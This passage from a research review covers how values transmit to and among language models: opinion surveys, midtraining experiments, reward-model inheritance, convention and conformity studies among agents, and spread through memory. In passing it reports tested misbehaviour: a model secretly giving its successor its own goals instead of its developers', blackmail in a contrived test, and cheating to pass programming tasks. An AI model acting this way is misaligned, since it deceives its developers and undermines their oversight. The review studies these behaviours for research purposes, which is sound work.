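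In Wightman and colleagues' survey, scores also changed little between some successive models. DeepSeek V3 scored 0.611 and V4 0.608, while GPT-5.2 scored 0.591 and GPT-5.5 0.581. This could be a sign of stable vertical transmission, but training each new version on much the same text would have a similar effect. Two models can also have the same average score while giving different answers.

### Whether a survey score measures a value

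The most serious objection to these studies is that a questionnaire may create the opinion it appears to measure. A person who agrees with a statement has usually come across the issue before and will still have a view on it later, but a model must produce some token in reply, and small features of the question may determine which one.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind surveys of models' cultural values: that a model's resemblance to a culture doesn't depend on how researchers set up the test, that resemblance on a few issues predicts resemblance on others, and that instructions can reliably make a model represent a particular culture. They concluded that current survey methods have significant limitations and need systematic checks.

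Other studies give reasons to doubt each assumption. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, five models changed their position on some topics when the researchers reworded the question. According to *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, translating a German voting questionnaire into English shifted models' positions by 3.5 points. Santurkar and colleagues found that the group a model resembled most overall was also the closest group on only 39 to 62 per cent of topics, depending on the model. The caricature of Russian opinion that Durmus and colleagues got from their model shows how poorly instructions can work.

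Forced choice also distorts the results, because a model may pick an answer without holding that opinion. When Santurkar and colleagues asked for a lettered answer, some models refused as little as 1 to 2 per cent of the time. Wightman and colleagues let models reply freely, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused or gave an invalid answer 20.8 per cent of the time. They then dropped eight questions that at least one model had never answered, most of them about controversial subjects or particular institutions. Allowing refusals can therefore remove the questions on which models' values differ most.

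A cautious answer can also look like agreement. A model that always picks 3 on a five-point scale is never more than two points from any respondent. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large had the highest overall similarity to Europeans, at 0.745 and 0.708, and both tended to choose the middle of the scale. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found a similar problem when models answered for different countries. The models' answers were close together near the middle, while the countries' actual results were much further apart.

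Models may also have been trained on the survey used to test them. Many researchers have tested models with the World Values Survey. Its latest wave covered 93,728 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). Wightman and colleagues chose the European Social Survey partly because the World Values Survey's questions and published results are probably in models' training data. A model that has memorised a country's results could reproduce them without any tendency to act on the values they reflect.

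Wightman and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Moore, Deshpande and Yang that models were relatively consistent on questions about values, but they found this in only some of the models they surveyed themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer in all 20 runs to 76.9 per cent of questions, while DeepSeek V4 did so for only 15.1 per cent. About a quarter of DeepSeek V4's answers differed from its most common answer to the same question.

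The studies disagree partly because they hold different things constant. Repeating an identical question tests only the randomness in a model's choice of tokens. Khan and colleagues applied a much harder standard by asking whether a result survives changes to the test and extends to other issues. A model can pass the first test and fail the second, just as a person might always give the same answer to a leading question but a different one when it is worded neutrally.

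A model's answer to a single question may change with the wording, but its average over hundreds of questions can remain stable if the changes offset each other. Santurkar and colleagues got similar overall results when they reordered the options and used other question formats. When Wightman and colleagues allowed for variation between runs, their absolute scores changed considerably, but their main comparisons of groups held. The finding that models broadly resemble educated Westerners is therefore more reliable than any claim about a model's opinion on a particular issue, such as divorce.

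Human surveys have related problems. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) describes research in which models were sensitive to wording in ways that resembled biases in people's responses. Questionnaires also work less well in some countries than in others. On Haslett and colleagues' moral statements, the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. But pollsters can check people's answers against how they vote or worship. Few of the language model studies checked whether a model's answers predicted its behavior in longer conversations or practical tasks.

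### Why resemblance doesn't reveal the source

Even if a model's opinions consistently resembled those of one group, the resemblance could have several explanations. Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups whose opinions were closest to those of OpenAI's post-trained models matched the raters OpenAI had described in an earlier paper, who were mostly young and often had degrees. Almost none of those raters were over 65, and older people were among the groups that all the models represented poorly. But the researchers did not conclude that the raters had passed on their opinions, because OpenAI had not disclosed who rated answers for its commercial models.

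Haslett and colleagues discuss three possible reasons why Chinese models answer like Americans. About half of web text is in English. Chinese developers may have distilled American models, as OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing. Developers in both countries also train models to be harmless, and on the moral statements, care for others brought the models closest to Americans. Web text would be an oblique source and distillation a vertical one, while a shared rule about harm would act as a single teacher, but all three would produce the same survey result.

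Comparing models before and after post-training can narrow the possibilities. The shift from davinci to text-davinci-003 suggests that later training moved OpenAI's models toward the opinions of liberal and wealthy people, though OpenAI disclosed too little to rule out other changes. Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of training with human feedback and were surprised to find no strong effect on which countries their model resembled. The model's pretraining text was mostly English and its raters were mostly North American, so both could have pushed it in the same direction. Anthropic had also trained it on principles that encouraged it to consider non-US perspectives, but it still answered most like people in the West.

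## Experiments that change the training text

A survey can show whose opinions a model's answers resemble, but not which training text produced those answers. Researchers can test oblique transmission more directly by training models that differ only in part of their training text and comparing their behavior. Pretraining each model from scratch is expensive, so most studies add documents to a finished base model. This stage, called midtraining, comes before post-training and uses ordinary documents instead of conversations.

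### Text about how AI behaves

Language models train on a great deal of text about AI systems that deceive or overthrow their makers. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether training on such text makes models behave worse. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text and midtrained them on another 50 billion, at an estimated $35,000 per model.

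One model was trained on unaltered text. For a second model, a blocklist removed 9.3 per cent of the pretraining text, consisting of material about AI and about hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000. Other models were trained on the unaltered text plus new documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which an AI faced a dilemma and behaved either well or badly. Language models from several companies wrote these documents in forms such as news articles, research papers and film plots. The filtered model mainly tests the influence of one oblique source, human authors, and the added documents test the influence of another, unrelated older models.

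The researchers then asked the models 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. In one, the model is designing its successor and can give it either the developers' goals or, secretly, its own. The table shows how often the models chose the bad option on the 2,671 questions whose dilemmas were covered in the added documents. All the models had the same post-training. The last two columns differ only in whether the model was called "an AI assistant" or "a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant" in its instructions.

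| Text about AI | Before post-training | After (AI assistant) | After (helpful, honest, harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 44.7% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Filtered out | 30.9% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Bad conduct added throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Bad conduct added in midtraining only | 67.2% | 46.8% | 42.3% |
| Bad conduct added at the very end | 73.5% | 47.5% | 42.6% |
| Good conduct added throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |
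| Good conduct added in midtraining only | 6.0% | 20.2% | 13.8% |
| Good conduct added at the very end | 0.9% | 14.4% | 9.4% |

Documents about good conduct had a large, lasting effect. Adding them throughout lowered the rate before post-training from 40 to 6 per cent on the 1,503 questions without matching documents, so the model had done more than memorise answers.

The evidence that human writing about AI makes models worse is weaker. Filtering it out lowered the rate at which the model picked the bad option by 14 points before post-training, but by only 6 afterwards under the fuller instruction. Random choice would give a rate of 50 per cent, so the unaltered model's 44.7 per cent may partly reflect indecision. That model was also the most likely to pick an option because of its position. The reported scores average over both orders of the options, which pulls such a model's score toward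 50 per cent.

The effect was also fairly narrow. The models hardly differed on a test of general personality. Fiction with friendly AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, had much less effect than documents about the dilemmas. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per mixture, so they could not measure how much of any difference was due to chance.

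### How 1 per cent of the text can matter

A model's predictions depend on context, and most web pages contain little information about what an AI would do when designing its successor. So the added documents, about 2,800 for each dilemma, had to compete only with other text on that subject.

Suppose text about AI makes up 0.1 per cent of the original web pages, and 45 per cent of it shows AI behaving badly. Adding 1 per cent of documents about good conduct lowers that share to 0.045/1.1, or about 4 per cent. Adding 1 per cent about bad conduct instead raises it to 1.045/1.1, or 95 per cent. The models' measured rates of bad behaviour were 9 and 51 per cent. A model that reproduced the proportions in its text would come close to the first rate but far from the second, so pretraining does not just average over sources.

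The timing of the documents also mattered. Models given the documents only in midtraining were trained on about 500 million tokens of them, less than 0.1 per cent of all their training text. Models given them throughout training received eleven times as many. Yet before post-training, the midtraining-only models had moved further in both directions, and Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for this. The models given the documents at the very end, where they made up half of the last billion tokens, moved furthest.

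Post-training then removed much of the difference between the eight models. Their rates ranged from 0.9 to 73.5 per cent before post-training and, under the fuller instruction, from 9.3 to 42.6 per cent afterwards. The main stage of post-training used only about 4 billion tokens.

The model exposed to text about bad conduct throughout pretraining ended up choosing the bad option less often than the unaltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad conduct easier for later training to target. If so, the text taught the model to recognise a tendency without adopting it, a possibility that the equations for cultural transmission leave out.

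### Larger models and other values

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports only partial success in extending these results. The company midtrained two models about the size of its o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the same documents, one model on those about good conduct and the other on those about bad conduct. It then trained both models to reason about mathematics and programming, without any safety training.

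On the original questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller differences. In more realistic conversations, the two models mostly scored alike, and both did at least as well as a model without midtraining. In tests of agents, such as programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment may make the subject more prominent for a model, however the AI in the document behaves. This would also fit the reversal that Tice's team found.

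The kind of document may matter. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports that Claude behaved better after training on stories about AIs behaving admirably and documents about its constitution, the written principles Anthropic trains it on. The improvement appeared in tests that were very different from the training documents. Training on prompts that closely resembled a blackmail test reduced blackmail on that test but did not improve results on a separate assessment.

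Those experiments all concern how AI itself should act, whereas Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) studied compassion for animals in *Alignment midtraining for animals*. They chose this value because developers pay it little attention, which makes the effect of added text easier to see. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on about 3,000 documents that presented animal welfare as a normal part of competent work. The model scored 77 per cent on their test of reasoning about animals, compared with 40 per cent for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. But the documents supplied about 27 times as many training tokens, so the difference may come from quantity more than format. The advantage disappeared after instruction training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

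### When post-training sets a model's opinions

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' opinions during post-training. They used Llama and Qwen base models with 3 to 8 billion weights and 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. At regular intervals, each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

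Most of the change came early in the first stage, when the models trained on sample conversations. The smallest Llama model's neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 points when it trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Nearly all of this shift came within the first 9 per cent of the stage. When the same base model trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, its supportive answers rose by 15 points and its neutral ones by only 1.

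The models followed the stances in their training examples. About 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67 per cent of those in Alpaca were supportive. Researchers usually choose these datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so the transfer of opinions was unintended. Transmission through WildChat is vertical because the examples are an older model's answers.

The next stage, which used pairs of preferred and rejected answers, had little effect overall. Bhatia and colleagues' description of the effect as minimal is slightly too strong, since one method raised supportive answers on climate change by 27 points. The effect was generally small because most pairs in the standard datasets differed in style or length and hardly at all in opinion.

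To test this explanation, the researchers had a much larger Qwen model write 9,453 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair supporting a position and the other opposing it. The results depended on the training method. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the model directly on the pairs, raised supportive answers on immigration by 53 points when those answers were preferred. When the opposing answers were preferred, it moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. Proximal policy optimisation instead uses the pairs to train a reward model, then trains the language model to earn high scores from that reward model. This method changed the same opinions by 2 points at most, probably because it penalises the model for moving away from its starting version. A weaker penalty allowed more change.

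Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a commercial model. It attributes most of Gemini's safety-related tendencies to pretraining and training on sample answers, not to the later stage of trial and error, but does not extend this claim to other companies' models. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that removing bad examples from the sample answers often works surprisingly poorly as a remedy for unwanted traits. It examined traits including negative emotion, confusion about dates and blackmail in a contrived test.

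### What reward models inherit

Developers usually make a reward model by further training an existing language model to produce a score instead of text. The reward model can therefore inherit values from that language model as well as learn them from the people whose preferences it is supposed to represent.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and those built on Gemma to words about love and relationships. One developer had trained a model of each kind on the same preferences. The Llama version gave its highest scores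 to forms of "freedom", and the Gemma version to forms of "love".

The same difference appeared before post-training, in the probabilities the base models gave to these words. It also appeared in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma assistants of different sizes, and generally grew with model size. These results trace the difference to pretraining, although the researchers did not identify the text responsible.

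They then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma assistant, with identical settings and the same 77,000 preference pairs. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stayed roughly constant. In runs with another dataset, it took about 100,000 pairs to remove most of the gap. Even that many did not close the gap between Qwen and either of the other families.

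A bias in the reward model can add to the one already in the language model. If training fully achieves its aim, the odds that a model gives answer A instead of answer B are

odds after = odds before × exp(θ(r_A - r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores, and θ is again 1 divided by the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting version. Suppose a base model is twice as likely to answer "love" as "freedom". If the reward model scores both equally, the odds stay at 2 to 1. If it has inherited a preference for "love" worth 0.5 points, and θ is 2, the odds become 2 × e, or about 5.4 to 1. Pretraining text would then have influenced the result twice, once through each model's starting weights. Christian and colleagues measured scores for single words, so the size of this effect in ordinary conversation is unknown.

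### What later training overrides and what it leaves

If values depend on the order of training, the last stage should have the most visible effect, while tendencies from earlier stages might persist less visibly. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models of up to about 110 billion weights. Each model had to choose a crew for a trading voyage, either by following a charter of seven rules or by picking the cheapest crew.

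The researchers midtrained one copy of the largest model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both copies then trained on 8,192 examples in which the two aims led to the same choice. When the aims later conflicted, each copy usually chose the aim from its midtraining documents, with the first following the charter 90 per cent of the time and the second choosing profit 92 per cent of the time.

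The researchers then repeated the last stage but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the opposite aim. These few clear examples outweighed a far larger amount of earlier text. The first copy now followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, and the second chose profit 46 per cent of the time.

This strongly supports the first half of the prediction, but "last" needs qualifying. In Bhatia's experiments, the final stage usually changed opinions little because its examples seldom favored one side. The most influential stage seems to be the last one with clear evidence about the value. A value that post-training never addresses could therefore still come mainly from human-written text.

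The charter model now mostly chose profit, but it still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. In a related experiment, a Gemma model trained by trial and error quoted the charter in its reasoning but then picked the cheapest crew. A tester who only talked to such a model would see the older value and miss the newer one, which appears when the model is given work. This shows that an earlier value can resurface in a different setting, though Baines and colleagues found it mainly in what the models said rather than in what they did.

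The evidence is mixed on whether the effects of these documents survive further training. A forum version of *Alignment Pretraining* reports that harmless fine-tuning partly undid post-training and moved models back toward the rates of bad conduct they had shown after midtraining. Conduct worsened in models trained on documents about bad conduct and improved in those trained only on documents about good conduct. But in the animal experiment, unrelated training erased the value that the documents had taught. The results might differ because Tice's team added at least 500 million tokens, while Brazilek and Tidmarsh added about 5 million. Documents about good conduct also failed to protect models against emergent misalignment when the models were later trained on narrowly harmful examples.

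Introducing a value earlier does not necessarily make it last longer. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) kept their data fixed and varied when measures such as rephrasing harmful text began. Starting after 20 to 60 per cent of pretraining often gave the safest models, especially after they were later fine-tuned on harmless data. Starting at the beginning, however, made the models easier to steer toward safe answers while they were running.

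## Group experiments on conventions and conformity

Researchers have studied horizontal transmission among running agents mainly with two kinds of experiment first used on people. In one, participants earn points for picking the same arbitrary name. In the other, a participant learns how others answered a question before answering it.

### The naming game

The naming game tests whether a group can settle on a shared name when its members interact only in pairs. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran it with groups of language-model agents. *Science Advances* published the study in 2025.

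At each step, a program picks two agents at random. Each chooses a name from the same list, usually of ten letters, without seeing the other's choice. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. Each agent's context lists both players' choices and the points from its last five interactions. The instructions tell the agent to maximise its own points and don't mention a wider group. All the agents in a group are copies of one model.

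The researchers measured how a Llama 3.1 agent with 70 billion weights chooses between two names, Q and M. With no history, it picked M 50.8 per cent of the time. After a match it kept the successful name in 99.4 per cent of cases, and after a mismatch it switched to its partner's name in 97.3 per cent. The table shows how three rounds might go for four such agents if each plays once per round and, after the first round, makes its most likely choice.

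| Round | Agents | Names they choose | Points for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | Q and M | -50 |
| 1 | 3 and 4 | M and M | +100 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | M and M | +100 |
| 2 | 2 and 4 | Q and M | -50 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | M and M | +100 |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | M and Q | -50 |

Agents 1 and 2 swap names after their mismatch in the first round. Agent 1 then meets another agent that plays M, and agent 1 keeps M from then on. Agent 4 switches to Q after meeting agent 2, but its next partner plays M. After three rounds, three of the four agents have settled on M, and agent 4 will probably switch back to M.

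Groups of 24 agents behaved in much the same way. With three of the four models, they agreed on a name by about round 15. Only groups using Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. In further tests, groups of up to 200 agents also settled on a shared name, as did groups choosing from up to 26 letters. Larger groups took about as many rounds as small ones, if the number of interactions per round is scaled to the group's size. But the agents earned points for matching and were told that examining the history was important. The experiment therefore shows that agents can coordinate without a leader when they have a reason to, but not that they always drift toward agreement.

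### A preference that a simple test misses

Any letter works as well as any other, so each should win about equally often. When the choice was between Q and M, no model showed a statistically significant preference in its first choice. Yet all 40 groups of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M, as did all 40 groups of Llama 3 agents and 36 of 40 groups of Llama 2 agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's groups split 26 to 14. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8 per cent of the time, so the evidence that Claude's groups favour one letter is weak.

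Ashery and colleagues conclude that a group can develop a bias that its members lack, but their measurements suggest that the bias was already present in how a single model responds to certain histories. A Llama 3.1 agent that had failed first with M and then with Q went back to M 84.8 per cent of the time, while one that had failed first with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45.1 per cent of the time. In a group of copies, every agent shares this bias, and each success with M makes the next one more likely. A test with an empty memory could not reveal the bias, and a developer who tests one fresh agent for an unwanted tendency could miss it for the same reason.

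### How many committed agents can overturn a convention

Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added agents that always used the other name. The table shows how many of these committed agents it took to convert the whole group. "Favoured" means the name that the model's groups usually chose when they started with no history.

| Model | Group size | To overturn the favoured name | To overturn the other name |
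|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the less favoured name without outside pressure. An earlier experiment with people supported a threshold of about 25 per cent, but no single threshold fits these models. The comparison between models is rough because the Llama 3 agents remembered only three interactions and had a different time limit.

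A convention that everyone follows can be fragile or very hard to change, depending on whether the model's own leanings support it. The equations for horizontal transmission don't include agents that never change. An agent whose training makes it ignore its peers could affect a group in the same way as a deliberate attacker.

### Conventions among agents with different weights

Ashery's agents were copies of one model, so they might have agreed partly because they started out alike. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* avoids this problem by using small neural networks that each start from their own random weights and never see human language. One agent looks at a scene, such as three colours, and sends one of 100 meaningless symbols to indicate one item. The other has to pick that item. Both then adjust their weights, and the listener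 also learns to imitate the speaker's choice of symbol.

The researchers trained groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents on everyday images until the agents had averaged 100,000 interactions each. In groups of all three sizes, two agents describing the same scene used the same symbol 91 to 92 per cent of the time. Agents therefore do not need shared weights to form a convention. Unlike the names in Ashery's game, these conventions are stored in the agents' weights.

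Agents could also work together without sharing a convention. In groups of ten that learned without the imitation step, listeners still picked the right item 99 per cent of the time, but agreement on symbols fell from 94 to 54 per cent. When half of the agents only spoke and the other half only listened, they succeeded 98 per cent of the time even though agreement on symbols was below 2 per cent, because the listeners had learned each speaker's private vocabulary. Successful cooperation between AI agents is therefore poor evidence that they have come to share anything else, including values.

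Agreement within a group made its language easier for newcomers to learn. A new agent needed about 10,000 interactions to learn the language of a group trained without imitation, and fewer than 5,000 when imitation was strongest and the language most uniform.

### Following a wrong majority

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), participants went along with the actors in about 32 per cent of these trials. When one actor gave the right answer, the figure fell to about 5.5 per cent.

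Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, adapted the design for 11 language models, using 3,299 multiple-choice questions on reasoning and language understanding. Each model first answered alone, then again after seeing the answers of six other agents. In some versions, the model had also seen these agents answer earlier questions. The table shows how often a model gave a wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly alone.

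| Model | Others wrong | Others wrong, but right earlier | Others right, but wrong earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 95.3% | 79.4% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 61.1% | 54.6% | 70.7% |
| Llama3-70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |
| Gemma2-27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |

The larger Qwen2 and Llama3 models resisted a wrong majority much better than the smaller ones. The last of the three columns measures how often a model answered incorrectly when the other agents gave the correct answer. Weng and colleagues call this a conformity rate, like the other two, but such a model has moved away from the majority, perhaps because the others had been unreliable.

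The number of agents that agreed also mattered. In the version where the others had been wrong earlier, Llama3-70B's error rate fell from 69.9 to 32.6 per cent when only three of the six agents gave the same answer. But Qwen2-72B followed a previously reliable majority more often when one of the six agents dissented.

Soffer and colleagues used a stricter measure, counting only cases where a model that could answer a question correctly alone adopted the majority's particular wrong answer. They tested 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. With seven wrong peers, the models conformed 13.3 per cent of the time on average. One small Llama model conformed in 40.8 per cent of trials, while no other model exceeded 16.9 per cent. When the researchers asked the models to reason before answering, the average fell to 6.7 per cent.

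### When several answers are acceptable

Current models still follow other participants when more than one answer is reasonable. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model filled a gap in a sentence, such as "the ___ destruction of the rainforest", 100 times. This showed which words it used by default and how often. The model then chose between words on a list, first alone and then after reading that other participants had all chosen the word it picked less often.

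When ten other participants gave a word that the model had sometimes used itself, the share of its answers that matched theirs rose by 49 percentage points. The share rose by 30 points for a word that the model had never used but that meant much the same as its favourite, and by 24 for a word with a partly similar meaning. It didn't rise for a word with a very different meaning. For words that a model already used, the rise ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

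Even one other participant moved the answers 22 points toward a word the model already used. The effect grew until about five participants agreed, then levelled off. In the simplest equation for horizontal transmission, one peer with a trait is as persuasive as five, so the equation probably underestimates how much faster a trait spreads once it is common.

These results suggest that peers mostly change which of a model's existing tendencies it displays. That could still matter for values, since pretraining gives a model many conflicting attitudes. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a series of small, plausible steps might lead a model much further from its original answer, but they did not test this.

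### Three reasons why agents agree

Agents may agree because they copy the majority, or because they treat other agents' answers as evidence about which answer is right. They may also agree without influencing one another, because copies of the same model tend to give the same answer.

The third explanation is the easiest to test. Researchers can ask each agent the question alone before it sees any other answers, as Weng et al., Soffer et al. and Rajasekaran et al. did. Ashery's results show that this test should include agents with different histories as well as agents with none. Researchers can also start identical groups from different majorities. If shared weights alone determined the outcome, it would be the same in every group.

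To separate copying from the use of evidence, researchers have to change the social setting while keeping the answers the same. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* by asking whether a meeting should display a banana or an apple in a room, a question with no right answer. They assigned each model a private preference for one fruit and told it that other people at the meeting preferred the other.

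Four of the six models switched more often when their vote would be public than when it was anonymous. GPT-5.1 hardly responded to publicity, but switched much more often when told that the vote would affect a later evaluation. Better evidence can't explain these differences, since the other people knew no more in one case than in the other. In a separate test, five models switched more often when the others had already seen the room's walls and lighting, which suggests that the models used the others' answers as evidence. So most of the models responded both to what the others knew and to how their own vote would be seen or used. The experiment probably exaggerates how easily models conform, since an assigned liking for apples is easier to drop than a tendency from training.

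Soffer and colleagues told a model that it belonged to Group Blue, then showed it seven wrong answers from participants in either Group Blue or Group Green. The labels gave no information about who was likely to be right. The model adopted the wrong answer 16.4 per cent of the time when it came from Group Blue and 4.2 per cent when it came from Group Green, compared with 13.3 per cent when nobody had a label. With reasoning, the gap was smaller, at 8.0 per cent for Group Blue and 4.8 per cent for Group Green.

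More meaningful labels also affected conformity. Models followed other AI assistants 17.4 per cent of the time and humans 11.8 per cent. They followed their own model family 16.4 per cent of the time and GPT models 6.9 per cent. Horizontal transmission may therefore work better among agents that present themselves as the same kind of system, even if their weights differ. Models followed a wrong majority from their own group more often when one outsider gave the correct answer (21.4 per cent) than when the majority was unanimous (16.7 per cent).

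Asking the models why they agreed is much less useful. Weng and colleagues asked two models to explain 514 answers in which they had apparently conformed. Llama3-70B acknowledged the influence of others in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2-72B in only 7 of 260.

### Moral and political opinions

An agent that chooses a letter to win points isn't expressing a value, because it doesn't matter whether the group says Q or M and the agent loses nothing by switching. Factual questions don't show whether values spread either, because a model that can identify the right answer has a reason to resist the group, and that reason may be missing when the subject is abortion or gender. Better evidence has to come from questions on which models have leanings but there is no correct answer.

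In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested groups of 50 copies of one model on 100 pairs of opposed opinions about social and political subjects. A program repeatedly picked an agent, told it which opinion each of the others currently supported, and asked which it supported. The agents kept no memory of earlier turns.

Across nine models, one formula fitted almost all the results:

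P = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

P is the probability that an agent chooses the first opinion. The group's balance, m, is the share that supports the first opinion minus the share that supports the second. Separate parameters represent two of the causes of agreement: h is the model's own bias, which all its copies share, and β is the strength of its response to the majority. The function tanh rises smoothly from -1 to 1.

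Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1, so the model slightly favours the first opinion. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses that opinion about 60 per cent of the time. If 80 per cent of the group supports the second opinion, m is -0.6 and the agent chooses the first only 12 per cent of the time. Support for the first opinion therefore shrinks further, and the group settles with about 96 per cent supporting the second, even though the model favours the first. This happens whenever more than about 60 per cent of the group starts with the second opinion. But if h is above about 0.27, the group settles on the opinion the model favours from any starting point.

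The experiments showed both patterns. Evenly divided groups of Gemma 3 agents always came to support gender self-identification over classification by biological sex, but when 90 per cent of agents started with the opposite view, virtually every group adopted that view. Gemma groups always ended up supporting renewable energy over fossil fuels. The formula predicted that a group could get stuck on the side its model did not favour for more than 60 per cent of opinion pairs with Gemma, 60 per cent with Gemini and 30 per cent with ChatGPT. De Marzo and colleagues call this outcome misalignment, meaning only that the group settles on a different view from the one it would reach from an even start.

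Committed agents could also change these groups' views. When 35 agents that always supported biological classification joined 50 ordinary Gemma agents, the group switched to their view and kept it after the committed agents left. In the energy case, even 225 committed agents had no lasting effect. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026), by Isotta Magistrali and Chen Shani, extends this kind of test from opinions to simulated decisions about security alerts, which are closer to the work companies give agents.

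Discussion can also change moral judgements without any committed agents. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) had identical agents discuss moral questions for six rounds. The groups were then more approving of breaking moral norms than the same model was alone. Shared weights can't explain the change by themselves, because the model had the same weights when it answered alone. Human groups show a similar shift, but the factors that predict it in people did not explain it in the models.

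An agent may also express a view in a group that differs from the one it started with. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), 80 per cent of the agents received instructions saying that they privately opposed a policy. With GPT-4o-mini, conformity stayed between 55 and 65 per cent in groups of 10 to 40 agents. But the dissenters' instructions also included sharing their thoughts "while fitting in", so the result may mostly measure obedience to instructions.

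Agents appear to resist a majority to different degrees on factual and political questions, but these studies used different models and measures, so their rates are not directly comparable. The studies also do not show that a change in opinion is a change in values. De Marzo's agents saw the group's opinions when they stated their own, and they had no memory and unchanged weights, so the opinion persisted in the group without any individual agent acquiring a lasting tendency. An agent taken out of a tipped group and asked the same question without the tally would presumably answer like any other copy of the model.

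## Experiments on messages and shared memory

An opinion can pass from one agent to another through messages and saved notes, and it can be lost or altered at each step. Suppose a customer-service agent, A, writes to agent B that generous refunds keep customers happy. If the software puts the remark in B's context, B may ignore it, repeat it in milder words, or make it the main point of its reply.

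When the session ends, a program may have a model summarise it and add the summary to a memory file. The summary may leave out the remark, or it may keep the conclusion and drop the reason, which turns a remark about happy customers into a rule to approve refunds.

A week later a third agent, C, handles a complaint. A search program typically gives C the few stored notes that best match its task, so C won't see the note about refunds if the complaint is about a lost password. But if A had written to five agents and all had saved the remark, C might find five notes that agree and treat them as independent evidence.

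The value can spread despite losses along the way, because agents can read a stored note many times. If B repeats half of such remarks, the summary keeps half of those, and the search retrieves a given note for one task in five, a remark has a 5 per cent chance of reaching C on a particular task. Over 100 later tasks, it would be read five times on average.

The note also has to survive the program shutting down. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) describes a common software component that keeps a conversation in a buffer and passes any preference in it to later runs. Whether the preference survives a restart depends on where the application stores the buffer.

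### How far messages move an agent

Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, measured how much an agent's answers shift when its peers' values do. They used the 56 values in the Schwartz Value Survey, a standard psychological questionnaire, and wrote ten yes-or-no questions for each. An agent read answers from five other agents, some of which had instructions to endorse or reject the value strongly, and then gave its own. Another model scored every answer from 0 to 10 for support of the value. The researchers fitted the line

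y = βx + c

where x is the peers' average score, y is the agent's score and c is a constant. If β is 0.5, a rise of two points among the peers raises the agent's score by one.

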